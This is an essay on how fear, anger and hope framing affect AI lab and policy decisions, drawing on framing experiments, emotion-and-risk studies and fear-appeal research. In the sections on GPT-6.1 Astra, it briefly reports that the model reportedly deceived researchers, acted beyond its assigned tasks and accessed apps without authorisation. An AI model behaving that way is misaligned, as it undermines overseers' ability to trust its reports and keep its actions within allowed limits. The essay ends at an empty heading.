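# How fear and optimism shape strategic decisions about AI

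## What emotional framing is and where it enters decisions about AI

Emotional framing presents a matter in a way that stresses its dangers, its promise or a contest over it, and so stirs fear or hope in the people who have to judge it. It can be particularly influential in decisions about artificial intelligence (AI), because the people who build and govern the technology rarely know how dangerous or useful the next system will be. They have to decide anyway, often under pressure from close rivals, and after years of hearing that AI is a threat to humanity, a cure for disease or a race with China. Research on how such messages work comes from several fields. Psychologists and political scientists run experiments on wording and emotion, game theorists model races between developers, and historians study how accurately rivals judged each other in earlier technology races.

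AI companies repeatedly have to decide whether to hold back a new model for more safety work. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that gain against unauthorised behaviour.

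A speaker can describe a delay of this sort as avoiding a catastrophe, since a model that oversteps its instructions in testing might do far worse once millions of people rely on it. Another might describe it as losing to a rival. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a careful version of this argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. The company argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. A speaker can also describe the delay as withholding a benefit. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points to the 170,000 people who die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might save many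 of them. Bostrom rejects the comparison of its development to Russian roulette and likens it instead to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease.

The delay could be equally long in all three descriptions. What differs is the loss that the listener has in view.

### Frames that reword the facts and frames that select them

A frame is a way of presenting something that stresses some of its features. A framing effect occurs when the presentation changes someone's judgement or choice. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguishes frames in communication, the words and images a speaker uses, from frames in thought, the things a person takes to be relevant. In these terms, a framing effect occurs when the speaker's frame shapes the listener's.

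An equivalence frame puts the same facts in different words. The best-known demonstration, which Druckman recounts, comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. Program A would save 200 people for certain. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those who read this version, 72% chose the certain option. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths: 400 people would die under A, while B offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Now 78% chose the gamble. Support for the sure thing fell from 72% to 22%, although nothing about the outcomes had changed. (Prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of choice under risk, attributes the reversal to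 people's greater readiness to gamble when they face losses.)

Equivalence frames for AI are easy to construct. A 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of no catastrophe are the same estimate. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, also counts changes of scale, so Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day and the corresponding 62 million a year express the same fact.

Emphasis frames stress different facts about the same subject. In one of Druckman's examples, people tend to support more government spending on the poor when they hear that it helps poor people get ahead, and to oppose it when they hear that it raises taxes. Both consequences may be real. The news about GPT-6.1 Astra shows how widely emphasis can differ for a single event. Jain's statement mentioned persistence and a bar that the model narrowly missed. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed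 apps* (Gangwar, 2026) emphasized deception in its headline and described a cancellation, whereas Beaumont described a delay.

Most rhetoric about AI works by emphasis, and so does most of the political framing that researchers study. Brugman and a colleague reviewed experiments in political communication and found that about nine in ten of the frames tested were emphasis frames. The three descriptions of a delayed release rest on separate claims: that the model could do serious harm, that a less careful rival is close, and that AI would soon save lives. Any of these could be true while the others are false. An executive who had never thought about the rival may change her mind after hearing about it simply because she learned something. Even equivalent wordings can inform, since saying "two-thirds support the policy" instead of "one-third oppose it" reveals something about the speaker's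 position. For reasons like these, Druckman concluded that citizens mostly use frames competently, apart from some isolated cases of incompetence.

But a selection of facts can also lead readers to conclude more than those facts support. Bostrom accompanies his surgery comparison with a simple calculation. Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years through rejuvenation medicine. Let x be the probability that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to about 33%. Bostrom says that the calculation counts only the interests of existing people and leaves future generations for later work. The image of a patient in surgery makes that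 restriction easy to forget. It also suggests a person accepting a risk for themselves, whereas a company that launched a superintelligence would be taking the risk for everybody.

### Two fears and two optimisms

Four attitudes do most of the work in arguments about whether to go faster or slower with AI.

| Attitude | What the person expects | Choice it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of the technology | AI itself will cause serious harm, through accident, misuse or loss of control | Test longer, restrict or delay |
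| Fear of falling behind | A rival company or country will gain a decisive lead in AI | Build and release sooner |
| Optimism about benefits | AI will bring large gains | Build sooner and spread the results widely |
| Optimism about control | People can manage the dangers, and the speaker can often do so better than a rival | Go ahead and fix problems along the way |

Survey evidence fits the first row. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared people's choices among regulatory proposals and found that those who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity preferred safety over innovation by a much wider margin than those who did not. Their worry was linked mainly to what they wanted the rules to achieve.

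The tendencies in the right-hand column have exceptions. Bostrom is very optimistic about the benefits of AI, yet for many settings of his model the best course is to move quickly to the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment. Haggstrom, in a critical reply titled *Full speed ahead*, points out that Bostrom has not abandoned his earlier view that premature superintelligence could plausibly wipe out humanity. Bostrom thinks the gains outweigh even a fairly large risk. So it is a mistake to infer how dangerous people think AI is from the speed they recommend.

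The attitudes combine easily, most famously in the thought that AI is dangerous, so we must build it first. Though it sounds contradictory, this argument combines fear of the technology with fear of falling behind (someone else will build it if we don't) and optimism about control (we would build it more safely than they would). It also assumes, though speakers seldom say so, that their own entry into the race won't make everyone else hurry and cut corners. Sceptics should focus on that assumption, which formal race models bear on directly.

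Anthropic's policy expresses fear of the technology throughout, but its firm promises to act on that fear now depend on where competitors stand. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped that commitment in 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The current text promises a delay in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its own precautions match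 theirs. The company adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that AI should empower people and leave them in control. They call this the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Governments also see reasons both to build AI and to hold back. In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) write that Washington and Beijing both recognise the risks of advanced AI, but each worries that restraint would give the other an advantage. Kritski and Almeida think the race frame, which presents AI development as a contest that one side must win, may raise the risks both governments want to avoid, because AI development has no end point.

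### Borrowed emotion and paranoia

Some emotions come from the decision itself. A researcher who feels alarm on reading that a model deceived its testers is reacting to a fact about that model. Psychologists call this integral emotion, and it can be a good guide. Kritski and Almeida defend it by drawing on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 that people can identify the evils they must avoid more easily than the goods they hope for, which would make fear a kind of early warning.

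Incidental emotion comes from something unrelated to the decision. An official who has just heard about a terrorist attack may rate every danger on an AI meeting's agenda higher, though she learned nothing about AI from the attack. Speakers can deliberately mix incidental emotion with emotion about the decision itself. For example, a talk about chatbots might open with footage of a nuclear explosion so that the audience's fear of bombs carries over to chatbots. Whether this informs or misleads the audience depends on how well the comparison holds.

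Paranoia, in its political rather than its medical sense, is suspicion of a rival that evidence does not correct. A company that believes a competitor is six months ahead, learns that it isn't, and relaxes was mistaken but not paranoid. A paranoid company would take the same news as proof that the competitor is hiding something, so no finding could reassure it. Anthropic's condition about being in the lead is not paranoid in this sense, at least on paper, because evidence about competitors can change whether its promise to delay applies. The company concedes, though, that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell which situation it is in. When rivals keep their progress secret, even a reasonable person may stay afraid for a long time, which can look a lot like paranoia from outside.

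### From message to decision

A frame influences a decision in steps. A speaker stresses some features of an issue, and a listener notices them and either forms a new belief or gives an existing one more weight. An emotion may accompany the belief, or may come first and shape it. The listener then chooses among the options that seem available.

Emotional framing can fail to affect a decision at any step. The listener may distrust the speaker, or feel alarmed but have no power to act. A frame can also change someone's reasons without changing their conclusion. Druckman cites research in which white Americans opposed affirmative action under two different frames, largely because of racial considerations under one and their own interests under the other.

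Frames also affect which options people consider. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports from committees in US states, found that the reports often presented AI as unavoidable and revolutionary. In this framing, government's role was to reduce risks, and the reports largely omitted the possibility of slowing or refusing AI. Industry had disproportionate influence on the committees' work. A legislator who relies on such a report may never consider delaying AI.

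It matters who the listener is, because different people control different decisions. Lab leaders decide what to train, how long to test and when to release. Investors decide how much money a lab has for that work. Officials can press a company to act without a new law. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer because of security concerns, as Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). Legislators write the binding rules, and voters choose the legislators. Voters have the least direct influence on any single release, but *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that competing interpretations of AI can have political consequences by creating coalitions, policy demands and collective action.

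It is hard to prove that a frame, rather than the facts, changed what any of these people did, and surveys alone can't do it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that attitudes among people who see AI mainly as a risk looked more emotional and ideological, while people who see it mainly as an opportunity judged regulation more by the content of the policy. This finding describes the frames people already hold, but doesn't show whether messages caused them, since anxious people may seek out anxious messages.

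An experiment gets closer because researchers assign people at random to different presentations and compare their choices. This is nearly enough for equivalence frames, which keep the facts constant by design. For emphasis frames, researchers also need a group that receives all the facts without special stress on any of them. If the difference disappears once everyone knows the same things, the message worked by informing people. The experiment also has to measure a choice, or something close to one, because a frightened reader may still support the same policy as before.

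Nobody can rerun a real decision inside a company or a ministry. Druckman raises this problem about manipulation, since identifying it requires knowing what people would have preferred under other, often ill-defined circumstances. The next best evidence is a record of what the decision makers knew and when, private papers that show whether they gave the same reasons in private as in public, and comparable decision makers who had the same facts but heard them framed differently. Public statements are weak evidence because a leader can choose a frame after the decision to justify it.

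GPT-6.1 Astra shows how hard it is to tell whether fear of the technology led a company to hold a model back. Tests had reportedly found that the model tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, and findings like those could stop a release however people described them. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when, as Beaumont noted, technology companies faced new pressure to answer for the abuse of their models. Separating these causes would require access to the internal discussions, or another company that saw similar test results and released its model anyway.

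## How fear, anger and hope change judgements of risk

Two theories cover most of what psychologists have learned from experiments that change the wording of a choice or the mood of the people making it. Prospect theory deals with wording and explains why people who think they are losing accept gambles they would otherwise refuse. Appraisal-tendency theory deals with mood and predicts that fear makes people cautious while anger makes them bold. The two theories seem to conflict when a company is afraid of losing, because prospect theory suggests it will take more risk and appraisal-tendency theory suggests it will take less.

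### Why people who are losing gamble

According to prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, rather than by where it leaves them overall. A value function turns each gain or loss x into a subjective value v(x). With the numbers that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the function is:

- v(x) = x^0.88 for gains
- v(x) = −2.25 × |x|^0.88 for losses

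Because the exponent is below 1, each extra unit matters slightly less than the one before it. The factor of 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as a gain of the same size.

Suppose someone must either lose 48 for certain or take an even chance of losing 100 or nothing. The sure loss is worth −2.25 × 48^0.88, which is about −67.9. The gamble is worth half of −2.25 × 100^0.88, about −64.7. The gamble therefore feels less bad and the person takes it, although it costs 50 on average and the sure option costs only 48. With the same numbers as gains, the sure 48 is worth about 30.2 and the even chance of 100 about 28.8, so the person takes the sure thing. (This leaves out the other half of the theory, in which people also give some probabilities more or less weight than they deserve.)

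The 2.25 doesn't affect either choice, because it multiplies both losses equally. The reversal comes entirely from the curve. A person minds losing the first 48 more than losing the next 52, so risking the extra 52 for a chance to lose nothing looks attractive.

Suppose an AI lab scores its market position in points. If it completes its safety tests on schedule, it will end up 48 points behind the leader. If it rushes, it has an even chance of drawing level and an even chance of a botched launch that leaves it 100 points behind. Managers who measure from the leader's position face the same losses as above, and they rush. They could instead measure from 100 points behind, perhaps because the lab stood there a year ago. The careful schedule is then a sure gain of 52, worth about 32.4 to them, and they prefer it to the rushed release, worth 28.8. The possible outcomes are the same in both cases.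 Repeatedly telling the managers that they are losing the race encourages them to measure from the leader's position.

This push is fairly weak. With these parameters, the sure loss must exceed about 45.5 before the managers prefer the gamble, so they would accept a gamble that is at most 4.5 points worse than the sure option. Explaining why a lab took a far worse bet would require another factor, such as overconfidence about the odds. The points also measure only the lab's own position, so they leave out any harm an accident does to other people unless the managers decide to count it.

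The effect of wording on choice is among the more robust findings in psychology. In Section 1's disease problem, the preferred programme changed depending on whether outcomes were described as lives saved or as deaths. This result has been replicated many times. In *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021) cite one project with 6,344 participants in 36 samples that estimated the effect at 0.62 standard deviations, which is smaller than in the original experiment but still substantial.

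### What fear and anger add

In 2000, the psychologists Lerner and Keltner proposed appraisal-tendency theory, which links each emotion to a way of reading a situation, called an appraisal. A frightened person feels unsure about what will happen and unable to do much about it. An angry person feels sure about what happened, usually blames someone for it, and feels able to act. They argued that people carry these appraisals over into unrelated judgements until the original problem goes away. Fear should therefore make new risks look larger, and anger should make them look smaller. Many earlier theories only distinguished pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, which implied that fear and anger would both make people pessimistic.

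Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, tested this with four experiments. The first three measured how fearful or angry people generally are. In the first, 75 students answered the disease problem in both wordings. Fearful students leaned towards the sure programme and angry ones towards the gamble, whichever wording they read. In the second, 601 students estimated how likely they were, compared with their peers, to experience various good and bad events, such as marrying someone wealthy or having a heart attack. Fearful students were pessimistic, while angry students were optimistic and resembled happy students more than fearful ones. In the third, with 118 people, the effects of fear and anger differed most for ambiguous events, where it is unclear how predictable or controllable the outcome is. In the fourth, the researchers induced the emotions and found the same opposition,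 which people's sense of control helped to explain.

Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated the first three of these experiments in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*. They point out that the original third experiment compared only people with extreme scores, and that some of the original results reached the usual threshold for statistical significance only when tested for an effect in a single direction.

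Lerner and three colleagues ran a much larger test after the attacks of 11 September 2001, surveying Americans nine days after the attacks and the same people again eight weeks later. Carnegie Mellon News' *Study Reveals Impact of Fear, Anger on American Perceptions of Terrorism* describes the second survey, in which the researchers showed half of the sample media coverage chosen to frighten them and the other half coverage chosen to anger them. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* reports results for 973 people aged 13 to 88. Fear raised estimates of risk and plans for precautions, and anger lowered them. People whose emotions had arisen naturally showed the same pattern. Men were less pessimistic than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80% of that gap. Angrier people also tended to favour more aggressive policies.

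Everyone in the experiment saw either a frightening or an angering clip, so it mainly measured how the effects of fear and anger differed. It provides less evidence of how far each emotion moved people from their ordinary state of mind. The researchers stressed, in an account posted by Schneier (2008) in *Security Perception*, that people had strong feelings and plenty of information about the subject. The experiment showed that fear and anger still affected their judgements.

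Angry participants' estimates of the risk from terrorism were probably closer to the truth than fearful participants' estimates. *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (The Washington Post, 2003) reports that participants put their own chance of being directly affected by terrorism in the next year at 20%, and the average American's at 48%. Almost everyone had overestimated the danger, so anger made estimates more accurate by lowering them. Where people underestimate a danger, fear would improve their estimates by raising them. Experts disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, so nobody can say in advance which emotion would make a group's judgement of it more accurate.

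### When a frame meets an emotion

Habib, Cassotti and colleagues (2015) varied both wording and emotion in one experiment, reported in *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking in the gain frame*. On each trial, a student received play money, say 50 euros, and could take part of it for certain or gamble it all. The sure option was worded either as keeping 20 euros or as losing 30, which leaves the student with the same amount. Before choosing, one group saw a fearful face, another an angry face and a third no face. The table gives the share of choices in which the 63 students in the final sample gambled.

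| Face shown | "Keep" wording | "Lose" wording | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 51.0% | 15.2 |
| Fearful | 24.8% | 57.6% | 32.8 |
| Angry | 50.4% | 58.0% | 7.6 |

With the "keep" wording, fearful faces made students more cautious and angry faces made them bolder. With the "lose" wording, the groups did not differ reliably. Fear therefore enlarged the framing effect, and anger nearly removed it by making students gamble more under the "keep" wording. I would not put much weight on the fear result alone.

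 The comparison with the no-face group reaches the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, with about 20 unpaid students on each side.

*Fear, Anger, and Risk Preference Reversals* (She, Eimontaite and colleagues, 2017), a Chinese study, found that induced fear and anger led to different choices about risk, but detected no effect of temperament. In the first experiment, 346 students answered the disease problem. Wording had its familiar effect, with 45% gambling when they read about lives saved and 73% when they read about deaths. How fearful or angry the students generally were made no detectable difference under either wording. In the second experiment, 160 other students watched a four-minute clip, either a horror trailer or news footage of child abuse in a nursery, and then made choices that determined their pay. Angry participants preferred the risky option and frightened ones the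 safer option. A passing emotion may affect choices in ways that a questionnaire about temperament misses. The second experiment had no neutral group, which was also the main limitation of the American one.

Rachev and colleagues studied responses to a real threat by giving the disease problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries during the pandemic, between March and May 2020. People who reported more stress and more concern about the coronavirus showed a larger framing effect, much like the students who had seen fearful faces. They did not choose the sure programme more often, although appraisal-tendency theory predicts that worried people will. This is a correlation, and people joined the survey through social media, but the sample was more than a thousand times larger than Habib's.

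### Which effects held up

Lu and colleagues recruited 780 Americans online, with an average age of 43, and measured their fear, anger, happiness and hope before asking about life events and the disease problem. The clearest result was that fearful people were less optimistic about their own future, with a correlation of −0.39. Fear had almost no relation to gambling in the disease problem (−0.03), and anger had a weak one (0.10). Both correlations were smaller than 0.12, which the team had set beforehand as the smallest effect worth caring about.

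Anger was linked to more optimism only when the researchers held fear and happiness constant. On its own, it was linked to less optimism (−0.15), because angry people are often fearful and unhappy too. Even with those controls, angrier people were more optimistic only about good events, such as a doubled income. They also expected more bad events, such as a car accident. In AI, anger could therefore lead a manager to expect victory over a rival without making the manager any less worried about an accident.

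Hopeful people were more optimistic about ambiguous events (0.43) and about life events in general (0.48). The result for ambiguous events contradicted the theory, which predicted that hope would resemble fear in these judgements because hopeful and frightened people are both unsure of the outcome. Hopeful people were hardly more willing to take risks by gambling (0.09), and the researchers detected no link between hope and gambling once they accounted for the other emotions. Part of the link between hope and optimism may exist because questionnaires about the two contain rather similar questions.

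Lu and colleagues reported no framing effect in their 2024 manuscript, but the wording probably influenced participants much as it usually does. On a six-point scale where higher numbers mean a stronger preference for the gamble, participants averaged 2.80 when they read about lives saved and 3.61 when they read about deaths. The regression behind the null result appears to estimate the effect for someone who scores zero on every emotion scale, which is impossible because the scales begin at 1.

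Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020), in *The influence of fear on risk taking*, combined 136 effects from 68 independent samples with 9,544 participants. Fear was associated with less risk taking or higher estimates of risk. The average correlation was 0.22, so fear accounted for roughly 5% of the variation between people. In experiments that induced fear, the average was about 0.15. The effect was larger in studies of clinically anxious people, and larger when real rewards were at stake (0.30, against 0.16 without them).

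Individual results varied widely around these averages, from −0.52, where fear went with much more risk taking, to 0.84. Stronger fear did not reliably produce a larger effect. Some of the variation may depend on how closely people engage with what frightens them, which is the subject of *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All*. If anger makes people bolder, as appraisal-tendency theory predicts, frightened people should differ more from angry people than from calm ones. The gap between frightened and angry people was, if anything, smaller (0.13 against 0.25), though the difference could be due to chance.

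Other research offers less evidence that fear reduces risk taking. Bartholomeyczik, Gusenbauer and Treffers (2022), in *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty*, combined 28 experiments on emotions unrelated to the decision. According to Lu and colleagues, they found that anger increased risk taking but found no evidence that fear affected it. Hurd, Price and De Jesus (2024), in *Trait Anxiety and Domain-Specific Risk Taking*, found a correlation of only −0.04 between an anxious temperament and the risks people say they take. Matsumoto and Wilson (2022) found that 307 students scored higher on a measure of risk taking after any of five emotions, including fear, than in a neutral state.

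The evidence therefore best supports a modest claim that frightened people expect worse outcomes and angry people are somewhat readier to gamble, but that fear's effect on choice is small and changes with the situation. Wording affects choices more than fear does in these tasks. Its effect in the disease problem, 0.62 standard deviations, is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.30, twice the average for induced fear.

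### Fear depends on the way out

A lab that is afraid of falling behind may be cautious because it is afraid, or gamble because it expects a loss. Its choice seems to depend on which option looks like an escape from the threat.

A lab may have to choose between finishing its tests and rushing its release. If its managers fear an accident with the model, they can reduce that risk by testing more. If they fear losing to a rival, more testing guarantees a partial defeat, and a rushed release is their only chance of avoiding defeat altogether. Either way, the managers are trying to avoid what they fear, but only fear of the model leads them to slow down. This also helps explain Anthropic's promise to delay a dangerous model when it has a clear lead. With no rival close behind, a delay does little harm to its position, so it no longer looks like a defeat.

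The strict version of appraisal-tendency theory predicts instead that frightened people will want certainty, and so will accept a sure loss rather than gamble. Lerner and Keltner's 75 students leaned that way, but later evidence mostly fails to support the prediction. In Habib's experiment, students who had seen fearful faces gambled on 57.6% of trials under the "lose" wording, no less often than the control group. Among Lu's 780 participants, fear had practically no relation to choice when the problem described deaths (−0.04). Wake and colleagues found an average effect of 0.23 when outcomes were presented as gains and −0.05 when they were presented as losses, but they had only five effects for losses, and the difference was not statistically significant.

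Fear appears to deter people from gambling much less when the safe option is itself a loss. The evidence that fear makes people more likely to gamble on losses is weaker, since the fear group's 57.6% was not reliably above the control group's 51%. A frightened lab could therefore take a risk because it sees its options as losses, and its fear might not stop it.

### Why anger at a rival may be worse

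A speaker can encourage fear of a competitor by saying, "They may be about to overtake us, and we don't know what they have," or anger at the same competitor by saying, "They copied our work and cut corners, and we can't let them win." Both are arguments for hurrying, but the second also gives listeners someone to blame and a sense that they can do something about the situation.

If appraisal-tendency theory is right, listeners who hear the angry version will be surer of success. Lerner told WVXU (2015) that angry people feel "they themselves will prevail or they will be the exception". Baruch Fischhoff, who worked with Lerner on the terrorism research, warned in Medical News Today (2005) that people who let themselves become angry may exaggerate how likely anti-terror programmes are to succeed. A lab could make the same mistake about its own crash programme or about the safeguards it plans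 to add later.

Anger might make the most difference to a lab that is ahead. Such a lab has a position to protect, so prospect theory suggests it would tend to be careful, and fear would push it the same way. In Habib's experiment, anger raised the share of gambles from 35.8% to 50.4% when students had something to keep, but added little when they faced a loss. A lab that already feels behind is closer to the second case, since it has a reason to gamble whatever its mood.

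These findings are hard to apply to AI races because most of the experiments use gambles decided by a random device, whereas the outcome of a race depends on what other people do. *Emotion, Decision, and Risk* (Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez, 2012) compared bets on gambles with bets on people, and Wake and colleagues list it among the few studies in which fear went with more risk taking. A frightened manager might refuse a bad lottery and still take a chance on how a competitor will react. Anger's advantage as a predictor of recklessness is therefore plausible for AI races, but it is small in the data and cannot be assumed to carry over unchanged.

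### From students to people who run labs

Students choosing between imaginary programmes may behave differently from executives deciding whether to release a model, but higher stakes do not necessarily weaken the effects of emotion. Wake and colleagues found larger effects of fear with real rewards, though Bartholomeyczik and colleagues found that financial consequences made no difference. In both cases the rewards were tiny by the standards of an AI company, and nobody has reproduced in a laboratory a choice that could lose billions of dollars or kill many people.

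A bigger problem is that the meta-analyses mostly concern incidental emotion, which comes from something unrelated to the judgement, whereas an executive's fear of a model usually comes from evidence about that model. The terrorism experiment comes closer, because its clips concerned the danger that people were judging, but it measured their estimates and plans rather than their later actions. Rachev and colleagues found that people's susceptibility to framing in a puzzle about disease was unrelated to whether they said they followed COVID-19 safety measures.

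A decision about a frontier model can take months of tests, meetings and reconsideration, so it matters whether the effects of a clip lasting a few minutes persist. *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2005) followed the national sample until late 2002. As Rachev and colleagues recount, inducing fear or anger still moved estimates of future risk apart, though by less than in 2001, and also changed how people recalled their earlier judgements. This shows that people still responded to emotion a year later, but not that the effect of one frightening message lasts a year. The change in recall also means that executives' memories of how dangerous a model seemed at the time are poor evidence. Fischhoff advised consulting historical records.

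When a decision involves a series of choices, a small effect of emotion could grow or cancel out. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) notes that real risks often build up through repeated choices, each of which raises the stakes of the next. A single cigarette, for example, matters mainly because it leads to more. A lab that cuts a week of testing after an angry meeting may find the next week easier to cut, or somebody may notice the problem in a calmer meeting and restore both weeks. Experiments with a single choice can't show which would happen.

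Direct evidence on people with real authority is scarce. Researchers can recruit such people, since Lerner has run experiments with military and national security experts as well as civilians, according to WVXU. Expertise might protect their judgement from emotion if they had made many similar decisions and seen how each turned out, as a weather forecaster does every day. The head of an AI lab releases a few major models a year and has never seen the catastrophe that safety tests are meant to prevent, and so has little experience for correcting a frightened or angry first judgement.

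## What fearful and hopeful messages about AI do to public opinion

Most voters know advanced AI mainly through headlines, speeches and campaign messages, so they depend more on other people's descriptions of it than people who run AI labs do, who can read their own test results. Campaigners who want stricter rules therefore have to decide whether to frighten voters, reassure them that the problem can be solved, or try both.

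### When a warning persuades

A fear appeal is a message that stresses a threat in order to change what people think or do. The standard account of how it works is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. Listeners first judge how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to reach them. They lose interest if the threat seems trivial or remote, but if it frightens them, they then consider whether anything would help.

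How people react to a fearful message depends on efficacy, which has two parts. Response efficacy is the belief that a proposed action would work, and self-efficacy is the belief that one could carry it out. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) gives examples of both. Telling people that a vaccine is the best protection against tetanus builds response efficacy. Telling them that they can easily avoid a cyberattack by logging out and using secure passwords builds self-efficacy. Frightened people who believe in the proposed action try to reduce the danger, while those who don't try to reduce their fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject or dismissing the message.

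Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that strong warnings changed behaviour most when they came with messages that gave people confidence they could act effectively against the threat, and produced the most defensiveness when they came with messages that gave people little such confidence. If this is right, a campaigner who says that AI will probably kill everyone, and offers no remedy, should expect many people to stop listening.

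Later evidence suggests that efficacy does help, but that a warning without it usually still persuades people a little. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples, totalling 27,372 participants. Compared with a weaker warning or none, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the message's position by 0.29 standard deviations on average, which put the average recipient closer to that position than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when it didn't. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. They also found no gain from raising fear from moderate to high (−0.05), though only 21 samples allowed that comparison.

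Bigsby and Albarracín left the overall estimate almost unchanged at 0.31 but revised the 2015 analysis's account of efficacy. Albarracín worked on both analyses. Warnings had an effect of 0.35 when they included a statement that the recommended response works, and 0.18 when they didn't address whether it works. Statements about self-efficacy made no detectable difference (0.29 with them, 0.31 without). Even warnings that cast doubt on the recommended response had a positive effect of 0.23.

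This could be encouraging for AI campaigners, since no ordinary citizen can regulate a frontier lab and campaigners can hardly claim otherwise. However, researchers have rarely separated the two kinds of efficacy. Bigsby and Albarracín found only one study that varied them independently and measured what people did or intended to do. About 80% of the messages they analysed were about health, where people can usually act alone. For messages about the environment or society, the average effect was only 0.06, from 11 comparisons. But Tannenbaum and colleagues had found no reliable difference between topics, so it is unclear how well the health results apply to a threat like AI.

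The effect of a warning may depend on how much people already know about the threat. In one drug experiment in Tannenbaum's database, warnings about marijuana had almost no effect on people's intentions, whether or not they used it, but a warning about a fictional drug had a very large effect (1.66, with 194 participants). Superintelligence resembles the fictional drug in that nobody has experience of it, while chatbots are more like marijuana because hundreds of millions of people have used them and formed their own opinions.

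Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, are more sceptical of fear appeals in general. They attribute the field's inconsistent results to flawed methods, and recommend threatening messages only where pilot studies show that the campaign raises efficacy. Stated attitudes are also easier to change than behaviour, which is another reason for caution. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, only one of which measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated.

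### The same warning in three tones

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger tested fearful and hopeful messages about AI. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. Every article explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if someone misused them or they escaped control. The fear article covered only these risks, while the hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce them. The mixed article began with fear and moved on to hope.

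The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Participants rated the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). Among readers of the fear article, the share choosing 1 was a third of the control group's, and the share choosing 7 rose from 2% to 9%. The effect might have been larger if readers had not found this article less credible.

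Roniger also asked about a six-month pause on certain AI development, and the fear article increased support for it the most. Readers who felt more afraid were more likely to want a pause, and those who felt more hopeful were less likely to. Perhaps people who have just heard that experts are making progress see less reason for one.

Support for regulation followed a different pattern. All three articles raised support, relative to the control group, for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Average support was highest among readers of the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant, so the result doesn't show that hope works better than fear. Readers of the hope article did think regulation would be more effective, and Roniger found that this belief and the article's greater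 credibility helped explain their support. Readers who felt more fear also tended to support regulation more. Both findings fit the standard account, because the hope article described a threat and then gave readers reason to think people could deal with it.

The hope article expressed optimism about controlling AI but did not promise cures or economic growth, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond when companies promise such benefits. The articles also differed in facts as well as tone, since readers of the fear article learned less about efforts to make AI safe. The mixed article came closest to giving people all the facts, and its readers perceived an intermediate level of risk. The additional information about safety work may have reassured them, or the hopeful ending may have.

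The main weakness is that Roniger used only one article for each tone, so some other property of the articles could have caused the differences, as a commenter from the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory pointed out. A clumsy sentence in the fear article, for example, might have made it less credible. Roniger asked readers to treat the results with caution, partly because she had tested many things without firm hypotheses. The role of the emotions is also less certain than the effects of the articles, because she assigned the articles at random but could only measure how people felt. People who already wanted a pause may have been more inclined to report fear.

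### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

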